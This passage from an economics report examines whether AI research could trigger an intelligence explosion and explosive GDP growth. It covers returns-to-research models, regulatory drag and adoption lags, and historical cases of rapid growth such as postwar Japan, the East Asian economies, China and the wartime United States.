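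The returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is above 1, each improvement adds enough AI researchers to make the next one come sooner. If r is below 1, the next one takes longer despite the extra researchers.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of A then takes 76% as long as the one before. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months. The last row of the table swaps in a lower value of λ, 0.62:

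| Returns to research, r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 2 weeks |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 0.6 | 4.5 months | 13 months | 39 months |

In the first row, progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months. That speed depends on an unusually high λ, at which doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Most of this literature assumes that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months.

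### Is r above 1?

The values of λ and β are averages from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r for three fields of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but only one of the three 90% intervals lies entirely above 1. The true values may also be lower, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Computing power grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from bigger computers. In an explosion driven by software alone, computing power would stay roughly fixed.

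Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that using a single r obscures two separate conditions. AI has to become able to do more of the tasks in AI research, and it has to do each task with less computing power. The slower of these two kinds of progress limits the pace of research. If AI only gets more efficient, the tasks that still need people hold research back, and if it only learns new tasks, the same chips have to cover more and more work.

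Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for the first condition and 1.07 for the second, both with wide intervals that extend well below 1. An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. The estimate for new tasks comes from METR's time horizons and an assumption about task lengths much like Barak's. But faster growth in time horizons, such as METR's latest figure, would raise the 49% only slightly, because efficiency is the tighter constraint in four out of five simulations. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. AI companies could probably narrow the range of efficiency estimates a good deal by publishing their own figures.

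Research also needs experiments, which neither calculation includes. Chan and colleagues report, based on the little data available, that software alone cannot drive an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments are a good guide to what works at full size, this obstacle mostly disappears. Nobody outside the leading companies has the data to settle the question.

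Training time is another limit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that progress cannot become infinitely fast unless the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. Suppose every new AI system takes three months to train, and four successive systems improve on their predecessors by factors of two, four, eight and sixteen. After a year, AI is about a thousand times as capable, which is still a finite gain. The table's two-week doublings would be impossible if each one required a new training run of three months or more. To double that fast, developers would have to keep improving existing models.

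### From AI research to GDP

An explosion in AI software would raise GDP only if it also improved the rest of the economy, where research pays off more slowly. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of r = 0.32 for overall US productivity, far below 1. Growth from automated research alone in the wider economy would therefore fade, but it need not if machines also build machines. In their model, output is technology multiplied by K^β, where K is all capital, including AI workers, and β here measures how much output rises when capital grows.

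Suppose the economy doubles both its capital and its total research. The research improves technology by 25% (2^0.32). If doubling capital doubles output, the better technology brings the increase to 2.5-fold, which is enough to more than double capital and research in the next round. Growth speeds up as long as β, the exponent on capital, is above 0.68. At that value, the extra capital raises output by 60%, and better technology brings the total to exactly double. Growth can therefore speed up even if scarce land or minerals hold production back somewhat.

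Trammell and Korinek reviewed economists' models of full automation and similarly concluded that automating production would raise growth dramatically, even without automated research. Automating research as well would speed up growth further, but automating research alone might not be enough to raise growth dramatically.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens before automation is complete. Progress in one field of research helps others, and higher output funds more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. For example, suppose a 10% improvement in AI software leads to another 6% through faster software research. If nothing else contributes, the next gains shrink to 3.6% and then 2.2%. If the same improvement also leads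 to better chips and bigger research budgets, which together add 5%, the second gain is 11%, and each gain is larger than the last.

In one simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the work in other fields, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The model would break down before then, but it suggests that explosive growth might require surprisingly little automation in the rest of the economy. The strength of the links between fields is much less certain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the same condition, with the economic feedback included, among the things economists still have to estimate.

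Korinek and colleagues find that faster research has an effect of under 1%, which fits these results because their model leaves out the feedback from research to AI and covers only three and a half years. If productivity normally grows by 1% a year and AI speeds up research by a quarter throughout that period, productivity ends up only about 0.9% higher than it would have been without the speedup.

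### More researchers or better ones

These models mostly treat better AI as a larger number of workers. Shulman thinks more workers alone would be enough to transform the economy. Japan's economy is much larger than Singapore's because Japan has many more people doing similar work. On this view, AI only has to match the best human workers, and greater intelligence would be a bonus. Shulman suggests that an AI system with the equivalent of a million years of education might be 4 to 16 times as productive as someone with a graduate degree, but surely not 10,000 times. Greater intelligence is also of limited help with some problems. Weather is chaotic, so even vastly more computing power would extend a local forecast by only a few days.

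Research may be different. Tadepalli points out that in the usual models, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe. If some discoveries need more ability than any number of weaker researchers can supply, superintelligence would add more to research than we would expect from its numbers alone, and the usual estimates of r would be too low.

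Better judgment is especially valuable where experiments are slow. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in trials on patients. Unlimited numbers of AI researchers could remove the other four years at most, which would make development 1.7 times as fast. But suppose one drug in ten now succeeds in trials. If a better understanding of the disease raised this to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems can already predict more accurately than human experts, in some situations, which ideas in AI research will work. There is less reason to expect this soon in medicine, where each prediction takes years to check.

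The gain from AI will therefore vary widely between fields. In a model by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), it depends on how many of a field's research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks limit progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts a century of technological progress in less than ten years, on the grounds that AI's capacity for thought is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. It predicts the largest gains in fields that need few physical experiments, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones in particle physics and drug development. GDP depends heavily on fields that need physical experiments, since cheaper energy, better materials and more capable robots all have to work in the physical world.

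New designs raise output only after someone builds them. In an economy that grows by 2% a year and replaces 5% of its capital each year, about 7% of the capital is new each year, so a better kind of factory takes decades to replace the old ones. In an economy that doubles every two years, more than half of the capital is less than two years old. Machines that build machines would therefore also spread the results of research much faster.

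## How much regulation and slow adoption change the result

The doubling times for a fully automated economy assume that builders can put factories anywhere and that everyone automates work as soon as it is profitable. In practice, projects need permits and customers take time to change their habits. Policy drag is the growth a country loses or postpones because laws, permits, liability rules or political decisions slow the building or use of AI. Adoption lag is the time people and firms take to test a new tool and reorganise their work around it, even when the law lets them start immediately.

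In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The law allowed hospitals to use the tool, but it worked much less well on real patients than its developer had reported.

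We can tell policy drag from an adoption lag by asking whether people would use more AI if the government repealed the relevant rules tomorrow. For most office work they probably wouldn't. Hardly any law stops a firm from checking its invoices with AI, yet most firms did not use AI in late 2025. In medicine or construction they more often would, because the law limits the work to those with a licence or permit.

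The two delays can also overlap. Suppose a hospital needs three years to reorganise its records before AI can use them, and a regulator needs two years to approve the AI. If both start now, the hospital waits three years, and abolishing the approval process would save no time. If the regulator starts only once the records are ready, the wait is five years. A forecast that adds the two delays may therefore count some years twice.

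### How drag enters a projection

Suppose AI would otherwise produce 30% growth for ten years, which would make the economy 13.8 times as large (1.3^10). Drag could take several forms:

- Fast growth starts two years late, and the economy grows at 2% in the meantime.
- Growth is five percentage points lower every year, at 25%.
- Growth is half as fast, at 15%.
- Rules hold 30% of the economy to 2% growth, while the rest grows at 30%.

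The table shows the size of the economy in each case, compared with today.

| | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drag | 1.7 | 3.7 | 13.8 | 190 |
| Two-year delay | 1.04 | 2.3 | 8.5 | 117 |
| Five points off the rate | 1.6 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 87 |
| Half the rate | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 16 |
| 30% of the economy held to 2% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

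In the last row, growth starts at about 22% (0.7 × 30% plus 0.3 × 2%). It then slows because the law has made the restricted part a weak link, which increases its share of spending. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, that share rises from 30% to 59% after five years and 83% after ten, so growth falls to 13% and then to 7%.

A two-year delay reduces output the most during the first four years. Halving the growth rate reduces it the most from then until about year seven. After that, the largest reduction comes from restricting a sector that makes up 30% of the economy to 2% growth. The delay leaves output about 38% lower permanently, whereas the loss from a lower growth rate increases every year, so even a five-point reduction in the rate becomes worse than the delay after about 12 years. Without any of these constraints, the economy takes ten years to become 13.8 times as large. It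 takes nearly 12 years with either the delay or the five-point reduction, 19 at half the growth rate, and 72 with the restricted sector.

The figure for the restricted sector depends heavily on the elasticity. If people always spent 30% of their income on the restricted goods, the economy would be 6.7 times as large after ten years. With an elasticity of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, the economy would only double.

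The effect on growth also depends on the kind of rule. The example assumes that the law limits output itself, as zoning limits the number of homes. A law that only reserves work for people harms growth less, because people who lose their jobs elsewhere can move into the protected work. If the other 70% of the economy became free and unlimited, total output would rise 3.3-fold with restricted output fixed, but 11-fold if everyone could move into the restricted part. A rule that requires a human lawyer may therefore harm growth less than a rule that limits how many people can become lawyers.

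A delay can also reduce output by less than the table shows. If a rule restricts only the use of AI while developers keep improving it, people will have better systems to adopt when the rule ends, and output may catch up.

### Using AI for less of what it can do

In Anthropic's model, policy drag and slow adoption both lower the diffusion share, which is the fraction of the work AI could do that people use it for. Anton Korinek, who leads this research at Anthropic, told Michigan Public that even amazing AI would have no economic impact if nobody used it. Korinek and colleagues change several inputs at once between scenarios, but their exact equations can also be used to calculate the effect of changing diffusion alone. The next table gives the rise in GDP at the start of 2030, compared with no AI.

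| Diffusion share in 2030 | GDP gain, extreme scenario's other inputs | GDP gain, substantial scenario's other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (as in mid-2026) | 6% | 2% |
| 20% | 12% | 4% |
| 40% | 26% | 9% |
| 60% | 43% | 14% |
| 80% | 65% | 19% |
| 100% | 92% | 25% |

These figures assume that displaced workers find new jobs, so they are higher than the published gains, which include unemployment.

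The gain in GDP rises slightly faster than diffusion. In the extreme scenario, cutting diffusion from 60% to 20% lowers average annual growth between mid-2026 and the start of 2030 from about 13% to 5%. AI in the extreme scenario adds less to GDP at 20% diffusion than the weaker AI in the substantial scenario adds at 60%. The model multiplies what AI can do by how much people use it, so a law that halves AI use lowers output exactly as much as halving the number of tasks AI can do.

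Suppose AI improves on schedule in the extreme scenario, but people adopt it a year late. The same equations then give 42% diffusion at the start of 2030 instead of 60%, and a GDP gain of 27% instead of 43%. A two-year delay reduces the gain to 15%. This loss is much larger than the same delay would cause over a long period, because 2030 is in the middle of the fastest part of the change.

Nobody knows what diffusion, the share of the work AI could do that people actually use it for, will be. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked nearly 11,000 US adults to estimate it for 2030. The median answer was 40%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 22% to 61%. With the extreme scenario's other inputs unchanged, that range gives GDP gains of about 13% to 44%.

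### Epoch's GATE model

*GATE* (2025) describes a three-part model of the world economy built by the research group Epoch AI. In the first part, spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. In the second, effective compute determines the share of tasks AI can do. Above a starting level, each tenfold increase in the compute used to train the largest AI system lets AI do an equal additional share of tasks, until it can do them all. If that takes five tenfold increases, each one automates a fifth of the tasks AI couldn't do at the starting level. In the third part, people, AI and capital together produce output, some of which pays for more chips and research.

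A single planner sets investment to make people's consumption over time as valuable as possible. Building up chips and other capital too quickly raises costs, which limits expansion. Weak links also hold back output.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the model can still exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating roughly 50 to 70% of tasks. They don't believe the model's dates. With its default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely, and the optimal AI investment in 2025 would have been $25 trillion.

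They therefore tested three extra frictions:

- AI developers can't capture all the benefits of their research, so they do too little of it. In the test, the planner acts as if each dollar of research spending were worth ten cents.
- Investors don't know how far automation will go. They start with a 50% chance that it stops at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it reaches all of them, and learn the truth only as it happens.
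- Workers whose tasks AI takes over never find other work.

With all three frictions, world output still grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and growth becomes explosive around full automation. The first friction hardly changes how much the planner invests at the start. Adding the second lowers initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is far above actual spending.

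The test of displaced workers is harsh, since many of them would find something else to do. But the three frictions cover only investment and jobs, not firms that are slow to use AI or laws that forbid its use. If people used AI for only half the tasks it could do, it would have to be capable of 80% of tasks before it did 40% of them. The 12% growth would then come later, perhaps much later if the last tasks are the hardest.

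Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the model leaves out the slow spread of technology through the economy, firms with market power and any separate treatment of robots. They suggest that investors may spend less than is optimal in the model because they expect regulatory barriers or punitive taxes on AI profits. Users can cap the size of training runs or tax chips, but the model has no rules against automating particular occupations. *GATE* mentions lawyers and judges as examples to include in a later version. The model also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would make growth faster. The test is therefore good evidence that underinvestment or unemployment alone would not keep growth near 2%, but it provides little evidence about the effect of regulation.

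### Could rules stop explosive growth?

Erdil and Besiroglu consider regulation as one of nine objections to explosive growth. Governments might restrict AI over privacy or copyright concerns, because nobody wants to be liable for unsupervised machines, or because a visible failure has frightened people. The objection has become more plausible over the past decade because the best AI systems need huge amounts of data and computing power, and big data centres are easy to find. A government could restrict the largest training runs, roughly as it restricts nuclear power plants. It could also bar AI from working without human supervision in courtrooms and hospitals, or read copyright law so broadly that developers could not use most of their training data.

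Erdil and Besiroglu argue that such rules would be hard to keep up. AI that could replace most workers would be worth far more than any recent invention and could give a country a decisive military advantage, so a government that held back would risk falling behind its rivals. Limits on the computing power used for training would also become less restrictive as software improves. They cite estimates for computer vision in which the computing power needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. At that pace, a system that needed a thousand times more computing power than the law allowed would come under the limit in about 7 to 13 years. A fixed cap would therefore only delay such a system, though the delay might be longer because researchers also need computing power for the experiments that improve software.

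Rich democracies have held back nuclear power for decades, even though the technology works. Its share of the world's electricity fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9% today. High construction costs and cheap gas contributed to the decline, so regulation doesn't explain all of it. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France still gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear plants. Arms control has been less successful, because several countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to stop them. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to be more like nuclear weapons than nuclear power, because the gains from it would be so large.

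They also cite the Industrial Revolution as evidence that regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth. England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s. By the 1840s the government saw the bans as futile and repealed them.

The English case is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows that a country struggles to keep its technology from others, not that it struggles to limit its own use. Competition also affects some industries much more than others. If one country's carmakers can't use robots, foreign carmakers will take their customers. But a country that requires human judges won't lose its trials to foreign courts, and most patients won't go abroad for treatment. Health care alone is nearly a fifth of the US economy. Governments could race to build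 the most powerful AI for their armies and laboratories while keeping it out of much of the civilian economy, just as countries with nuclear weapons have closed nuclear power plants.

Competition between countries would still put some pressure on protected sectors. Voters might notice if people in a neighbouring country got better health care at a tenth of the price, and a country that grew much more slowly would eventually have less money for defence. These pressures probably take years to change a law. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation may delay AI's economic impact, but they assess whether it could keep growth near its historical rate for several decades. A ten-year delay would fit their conclusion, yet it would make most forecasts of double-digit growth in the early 2030s wrong.

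Competition may do even less to shorten ordinary adoption lags. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes more than AI capabilities will. They agree that AI is transformative but disagree with the view, which they attribute to many AI company chief executives, that superintelligence will remove these bottlenecks. They value institutions as a source of stability but think those institutions need serious reform.

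If they are right, faster progress in AI will raise growth much less than developers expect, because adoption will stay low as capabilities rise. But their article announces a new research organisation and gives no figure for how fast organisations can change. Much depends on whether AI can speed up its own adoption. If an AI system can learn a firm's procedures as a new employee would, the firm needs less reorganisation than a factory did when it switched from steam to electricity. New firms can also build their work around AI from the start and take business from older ones. This is possible in software, but much harder in industries where a new firm needs a licence.

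### Data centres and prescriptions

Some rules restrict building AI, and others restrict using it. In the United States, voters in several places have begun to restrict building AI by limiting where data centres can go.

In April 2026, Port Washington, Wisconsin, held the first US referendum to restrict data centres. It passed by roughly two to one, according to Katzenberger (2026), *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*. Around then, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five local measures in four states. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres permanently, with 88% in favour, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

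The Monterey Park ban stays in force unless voters reverse it in a later election. Katzenberger reports that supporters of the Port Washington measure said it could be a blueprint for opponents of AI infrastructure around the country.

So far these votes probably cause only small delays. The United States has more than 19,000 cities and towns, and a developer can move a rejected project elsewhere, though sites with enough electricity are much scarcer. The effect would be larger if whole states followed. In Anthropic's model, obstacles to building would make capital less responsive to high returns, which could cut the extreme scenario's GDP gain by about a third. A national ban would move some of the investment, and the GDP that comes with it, to other countries, but Americans could still use AI that runs on computers abroad.

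Rules on who may prescribe drugs restrict the use of AI. For example, a state could let an AI system prescribe treatments for a single skin condition, but require a doctor to approve every prescription for the first 500 patients and check a sample after that.

The stages need not take long. At 20 patients a day, the system would reach its 500th patient in less than a month. The approval's limit to one condition matters much more. Suppose each new condition needs its own six-month approval. Approving 100 conditions one after another would take the state 50 years, and for most of that time medicine would resemble the restricted sector in the earlier example. The state would need only six months if it handled them all at once. An equally strict safety check can therefore cause a short delay or decades of slow growth, depending on how many approvals the regulator can process at a time.

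### Rules that raise output

The rules considered so far only reduce output, but some rules could raise it. Anthropic's scenarios leave out both policy responses and catastrophic risks, so they don't measure the benefit of preventing a disaster, but a rough calculation can estimate it. Suppose a safety rule lowers growth from 30% to 29%. After ten years the economy is 12.8 times as large instead of 13.8, a loss of 7.4%. If the rule also removes a risk of more than 7.4% that a catastrophe destroys the whole economy during the decade, expected output is higher with the rule. A rule that lowers growth from 30% to 25% would have to remove a risk of more than 32%. For a disaster that destroys half of all output, both thresholds double. These thresholds count only output, and most people would accept a larger loss of output to prevent a disaster that also killed many people.

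Rules can also make people more willing to use AI. Patients who distrust an AI doctor might accept one that a regulator has tested, and an insurer might cover its mistakes. In the extreme scenario of the Anthropic model, AI cuts the cost of a task by 55%. Suppose compulsory checks reduce that saving to 45% but persuade people to use AI for 60% of the work it can do instead of 40%. The GDP gain would then rise from 26% to 39%. Nobody has shown that safety rules increase use by that much. A regulator could test this by loosening supervision in stages, publishing the error rates from each stage, and checking whether patients then chose the AI more often.

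## The fastest sustained growth on record

No country has yet grown unusually fast because of AI, so evidence on how fast a large economy can grow comes from growth with other causes. No large economy has sustained growth much above 10% a year for decades. The closest cases were all poorer countries catching up with richer ones. The United States, an economy at the technological frontier, has grown that fast only once, between the low point of the Great Depression and the height of the Second World War.

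The table shows the main cases, with the long-run US record for comparison.

| Economy | Period | Growth of GDP per person, a year | Doubling time | Income at start (US = 100) | Population at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1950–1973 | 8.1% | 9 years | 20 | 83 million |
| South Korea | 1962–1991 | 6.9% | 10 years | 10 | 26 million |
| Taiwan | 1962–1994 | 6.8% | 11 years | 12 | 11.5 million |
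| China | 1977–2010 | 8.2% | 9 years | 5 | 950 million |
| United States | 1870–2024 | 1.9% | 37 years | 100 | 40 million |

The rates for South Korea, Taiwan and China are based on figures in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014), which come from the Penn World Table, a standard international data set. The rates for South Korea and China each average two consecutive periods of fast growth. The US rate comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas chart described in Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*. The Japanese rate, starting incomes and populations are approximate.

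Populations grew too, so total real GDP rose by roughly 9% a year in all four Asian economies and doubled about every eight years. Sarel (1995) calculates in *Growth in East Asia* that the average South Korean in 1990 was 638% richer than their parents had been in 1960, while the average gain outside Asia was 72%.

Countries that industrialised later generally did so faster. According to the lecture notes *Technological Changes and Industrial Transformation* (2024), income per person took 55 years to rise from $2,000 to $4,000 (in 1990 prices) in Britain and 45 years in the United States. The same doubling took 15 years in South Korea and 10 in Taiwan. South Korea and Taiwan were catching up and could adopt existing technology, while Britain and the United States had to wait for much of theirs to be invented.

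### How fast did China really grow?

China matters most for this record because it is by far the largest case, but economists have long doubted its official statistics, which show GDP growing by 9.6% a year from 1978 to 2003. The economic historian Angus Maddison thought the government had exaggerated growth in industry and some services, and *Measuring the Economic Performance of Transition Economies* (Maddison, 2009) lowers the rate to 7.9%. Over those 25 years, the economy would have grown to 9.9 times its original size at the official rate and 6.7 times at Maddison's.

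Other estimates also put China's growth below the official figures. NBER's *How Fast Has China Grown?* reports economist Alwyn Young's estimate that growth from 1986 to 1998 was 6.2% a year, compared with the official 9.2%. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses value-added tax data, which local officials have less room to manipulate, and finds that growth from 2008 to 2016 was 1.7 percentage points a year lower than reported. Local governments had increasingly overstated output after 2008, and the national statistics office had not increased its correction to match.

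The corrections are also disputed. Holz (2006), in *China's Reform Period Economic Growth*, questions the reliability of Maddison's earlier estimates, which lowered measured growth from 1978 to 1995 by 2.39 percentage points a year. The Penn World Table adopted those estimates, so the dispute affects international comparisons as well as studies of China.

All these corrections lower the estimate of China's growth, so none of them raises the historical maximum. Even at Maddison's rate, China's GDP doubled about every nine years for a quarter of a century, which is extraordinary for a country of a billion people.

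### How rare fast growth is

In its 2008 *Growth Report*, the Commission on Growth and Development, a group of policymakers and economists, counted 13 economies whose growth had averaged at least 7% a year for 25 years or longer since 1950. They were Botswana, Brazil, China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Malta, Oman, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand. At 7% a year, an economy becomes 5.4 times as large in 25 years.

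Growth of 10% is much harder to sustain. *Learning from Double-Digit Growth Experiences* (Werker, 2012) uses World Bank data from 1960 to 2010 to identify 33 periods of at least eight years in which a country's real GDP grew by an average of 10% a year or more. No country had more than one. Exports of oil, diamonds or other natural resources helped drive 17 of the 33. Nine were at least partly recoveries from war, and nine relied on foreign aid or money that migrants sent home. Some periods fit more than one of these descriptions.

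Of the 33 countries, only Brazil, China, Japan and Nigeria had more than 50 million people when their episodes began. Nigeria was recovering from a civil war and expanding its oil exports. Brazil's episode lasted from 1966 to 1975 and Japan's from 1960 to 1969. China's was the longest, at 33 years, but its growth did not necessarily average 10% over the whole episode. Werker joined overlapping eight-year periods into a single episode, so slower years could lower the average.

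South Korea is missing from the list, although Besiroglu names it as an example of double-digit growth. Later revisions to the country's national accounts put growth in the late 1960s and early 1970s above 10%, so it would probably qualify today. Taiwan is missing because the World Bank doesn't publish data for it.

Werker also compared these episodes with 148 in which growth averaged 6 to 7%. The faster-growing countries did worse on every measure of the business environment, such as the cost of starting a company. They earned 24% of GDP from natural resources, compared with 7.5% in the slower group. Very fast growth therefore often reflected an oil boom rather than an unusually well-run economy. Population also grew faster in the faster group, by 2.8% a year instead of 2.0%, which explains a small part of the difference in total growth.

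### How fast growth ends

Pritchett and Summers found 28 episodes since 1950 in which growth per person, a measure that removes the effect of population, exceeded 6% a year. The median episode lasted nine years. Their method cannot detect episodes shorter than eight years, so this median probably overstates how long such growth usually lasts.

Of the 21 episodes that had ended by 2010, 19 ended in a slowdown. The exceptions were South Korea in 1982 and China in 1991, where growth sped up further. In the median case, growth fell by 4.65 percentage points, to 2.1% a year, which is close to the world average. Japan's fastest period ended in 1970, when growth per person fell from 9.0% to 3.4%.

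This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusual results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Pritchett and Summers found that a country's growth in one decade only weakly predicts its growth in the next. Their regressions typically give a coefficient of about 0.3, so a country that grows five percentage points faster than average in one decade would be expected to grow about 1.5 points faster than average in the next.

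Many countries slowed down long before they reached the frontier, so having less left to copy as they caught up is probably not the full explanation. Brazil's income per person grew by 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980 and then hardly at all for 22 years, although Brazil was still much poorer than the United States. In Pritchett and Summers' estimates, a country's growth rate also predicts a slowdown much better than its income does. At China's 2011 income, the chance of a slowdown around any given year was 4.5% for a country with average growth and 14.4% for one growing as fast as China. Raising income per person from about $7,000 to $20,000 added only about one percentage point to either figure.

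They don't claim to know why each boom ends, and they are more confident that fast growth will slow than they are about when or how. In 2014, their regressions suggested that China's income per person would grow by about 5% a year from 2013 to 2023, half the pace of the previous decade. Official figures put the actual rate between 5% and 6%. The forecast did well given that its only information about China was the country's income and past growth.

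### What produced the Asian booms

South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore grew quickly partly because they put far more people and equipment to work. Between 1966 and 1990, the share of Singapore's population with a job rose from 27% to 51%. Investment rose from 11% of Singapore's GDP in 1960 to 47% in 1984, and from about 5% of South Korea's in the early 1950s to nearly 40% in 1991. People also spent longer in school. The share of South Korean workers with at least some secondary education rose from 27% to 75% in 24 years.

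Many workers moved from farms to factories and offices, where they produced more. In *The Tyranny of Numbers*, Young (1994) finds that leaving agriculture out of the figures lowers growth in output per worker by 0.6 percentage points a year in Taiwan and 0.7 in South Korea.

Young then estimated how much growth was left for total factor productivity (TFP). The next table shows the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of income in each economy. Labour includes improvements in education, and the figures for South Korea and Taiwan leave out farming.

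| Economy | Output growth a year | From capital | From labour | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1966–1990 | 10.4% | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan, 1966–1990 | 9.6% | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Singapore, 1966–1990 | 8.5% | 6.1 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| Hong Kong, 1966–1991 | 7.3% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Output grew at an almost unprecedented rate, but TFP did not. Even Taiwan's 2.4% may be too high, because its statisticians assumed that government employees became more productive every year. Young's estimate falls to 1.9% under the usual assumption that they did not.

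Most of these sources of growth could provide only one-off gains, though together those gains took decades to run out. If the share of Singapore's population with a job had kept rising at the same rate for another 24 years, it would have reached 96% of the whole population, including children and pensioners. An economy also can't double the share of output it invests very often.

The result for Singapore started a long argument. *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?* (Hsieh, 2002) estimated TFP from wages and returns on capital instead of from quantities of labour and equipment. If an economy produces more from the same inputs, somebody must be earning more per hour or per machine. Singapore had built up so much capital that, without better technology, the return on it should have fallen sharply, but Hsieh found that it had stayed constant. This implied TFP growth more than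 two percentage points higher than Young's estimate for Singapore and one point higher for Taiwan, with little difference for South Korea or Hong Kong.

*Growth Accounting with Misallocation* (Fernald and Neiman, 2010) offers a way to reconcile the two results for Singapore. Hsieh used market interest rates and other general measures of the return on capital, but the government gave some firms much better terms. In 1974, when market rates averaged 10%, it lent to a shipbuilder at 5.5% and to Singapore Airlines at 6.5%. Foreign manufacturers also paid much lower taxes. After allowing for such favours and for monopoly profits, Fernald and Neiman conclude that Singapore's technology got slightly worse over two decades, which is close to Young's original estimate. The favoured firms' output grew by nearly 10% a year without any improvement in technology. The paper gives good reason to prefer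 Young's figure for Singapore, but it doesn't settle the smaller disagreement over Taiwan.

Japan relied more on better technology. *Economic Growth in East Asia* reproduces estimates by the economists Kim and Lau, who attribute 46% of Japan's growth from 1957 to 1990 to technical progress. Total growth was 6.7% a year, so technical progress contributed about 3 percentage points a year, twice the US figure for 1948 to 1990. They attribute only about 15% of growth in South Korea and Taiwan to technical progress, even less than Young's figures suggest.

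Some estimates put China's TFP growth after 1978 as high as 4% a year, which would make its boom quite different from Singapore's. But Young calls productivity growth outside farming from 1978 to 1998 "respectable, but not outstanding". If official figures exaggerate output, they also exaggerate TFP.

Foreign technology could have been important even where TFP growth was low. When a South Korean company bought a modern Japanese loom, growth accounting recorded much of the benefit as investment. Without better machines to buy, South Korea would have had to keep adding copies of old ones, and each would have added less to output than the last. Growth accounting measures how quickly capital grew, but not how much a country would have invested without new technology.

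### Slow and steady at the frontier

Frontier economies have never grown like this for long. US income per person grew about 18-fold over the 154 years in the Dallas Fed's chart. Electricity, cars and computers all arrived in that period, but none changed the long-run growth rate much. The United States was not yet the richest country in 1870, so its early growth included some catching up with Britain.

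Other rich countries have been similarly predictable. Pritchett and Summers imagine a forecaster who knew only Denmark's income per person in 1910 and its growth rate around that time, 1.9% a year. Extending that rate for a century would have given $23,212 in 2010, at 1990 prices, and the actual figure was $23,513. The method works for Denmark because its growth was already close to the world average. It would have failed badly for Japan in 1970 or Brazil in 1980.

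### The United States at war

The main exception among economies at the technological frontier is the United States during the Second World War. According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, real GDP grew by 17.7% in 1941, 18.9% in 1942 and 17.0% in 1943, which made the economy 64% larger in three years.

Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth requires world output to be at least 30% above its highest earlier level. The United States would have passed a similar test for GDP per person, with a threshold of 15%, in 1941, 1942 and 1943. US GDP per person had already passed its 1929 level by 1940, so the peak to beat in each of those years was the previous year's level. After subtracting population growth of 1 to 1.4% a year, GDP per person exceeded that peak by about 17% in 1941, 18% in 1942 and just over 15% in 1943.

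The country could grow this fast partly because it had a great deal of unused capacity. Unemployment fell from about 15% in 1940 to about 2% by 1943. Factories added shifts, people worked longer hours, and millions of women took paid jobs. The government bought whatever the arms industry could make, and military spending rose from about 2% of GDP to about 40%.

But idle capacity cannot explain all of the wartime growth. If income per person had grown at its old trend rate of 1.9% a year from its 1929 peak, it would have been 30% higher by 1943. It was actually about 75% higher, so the war raised output far above that trend.

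Some of that extra output is hard to value. The government controlled many prices and was the only buyer of tanks and bombers, so they had no ordinary market price. Households gained much less than the GDP figures suggest because most of the additional production went to the war.

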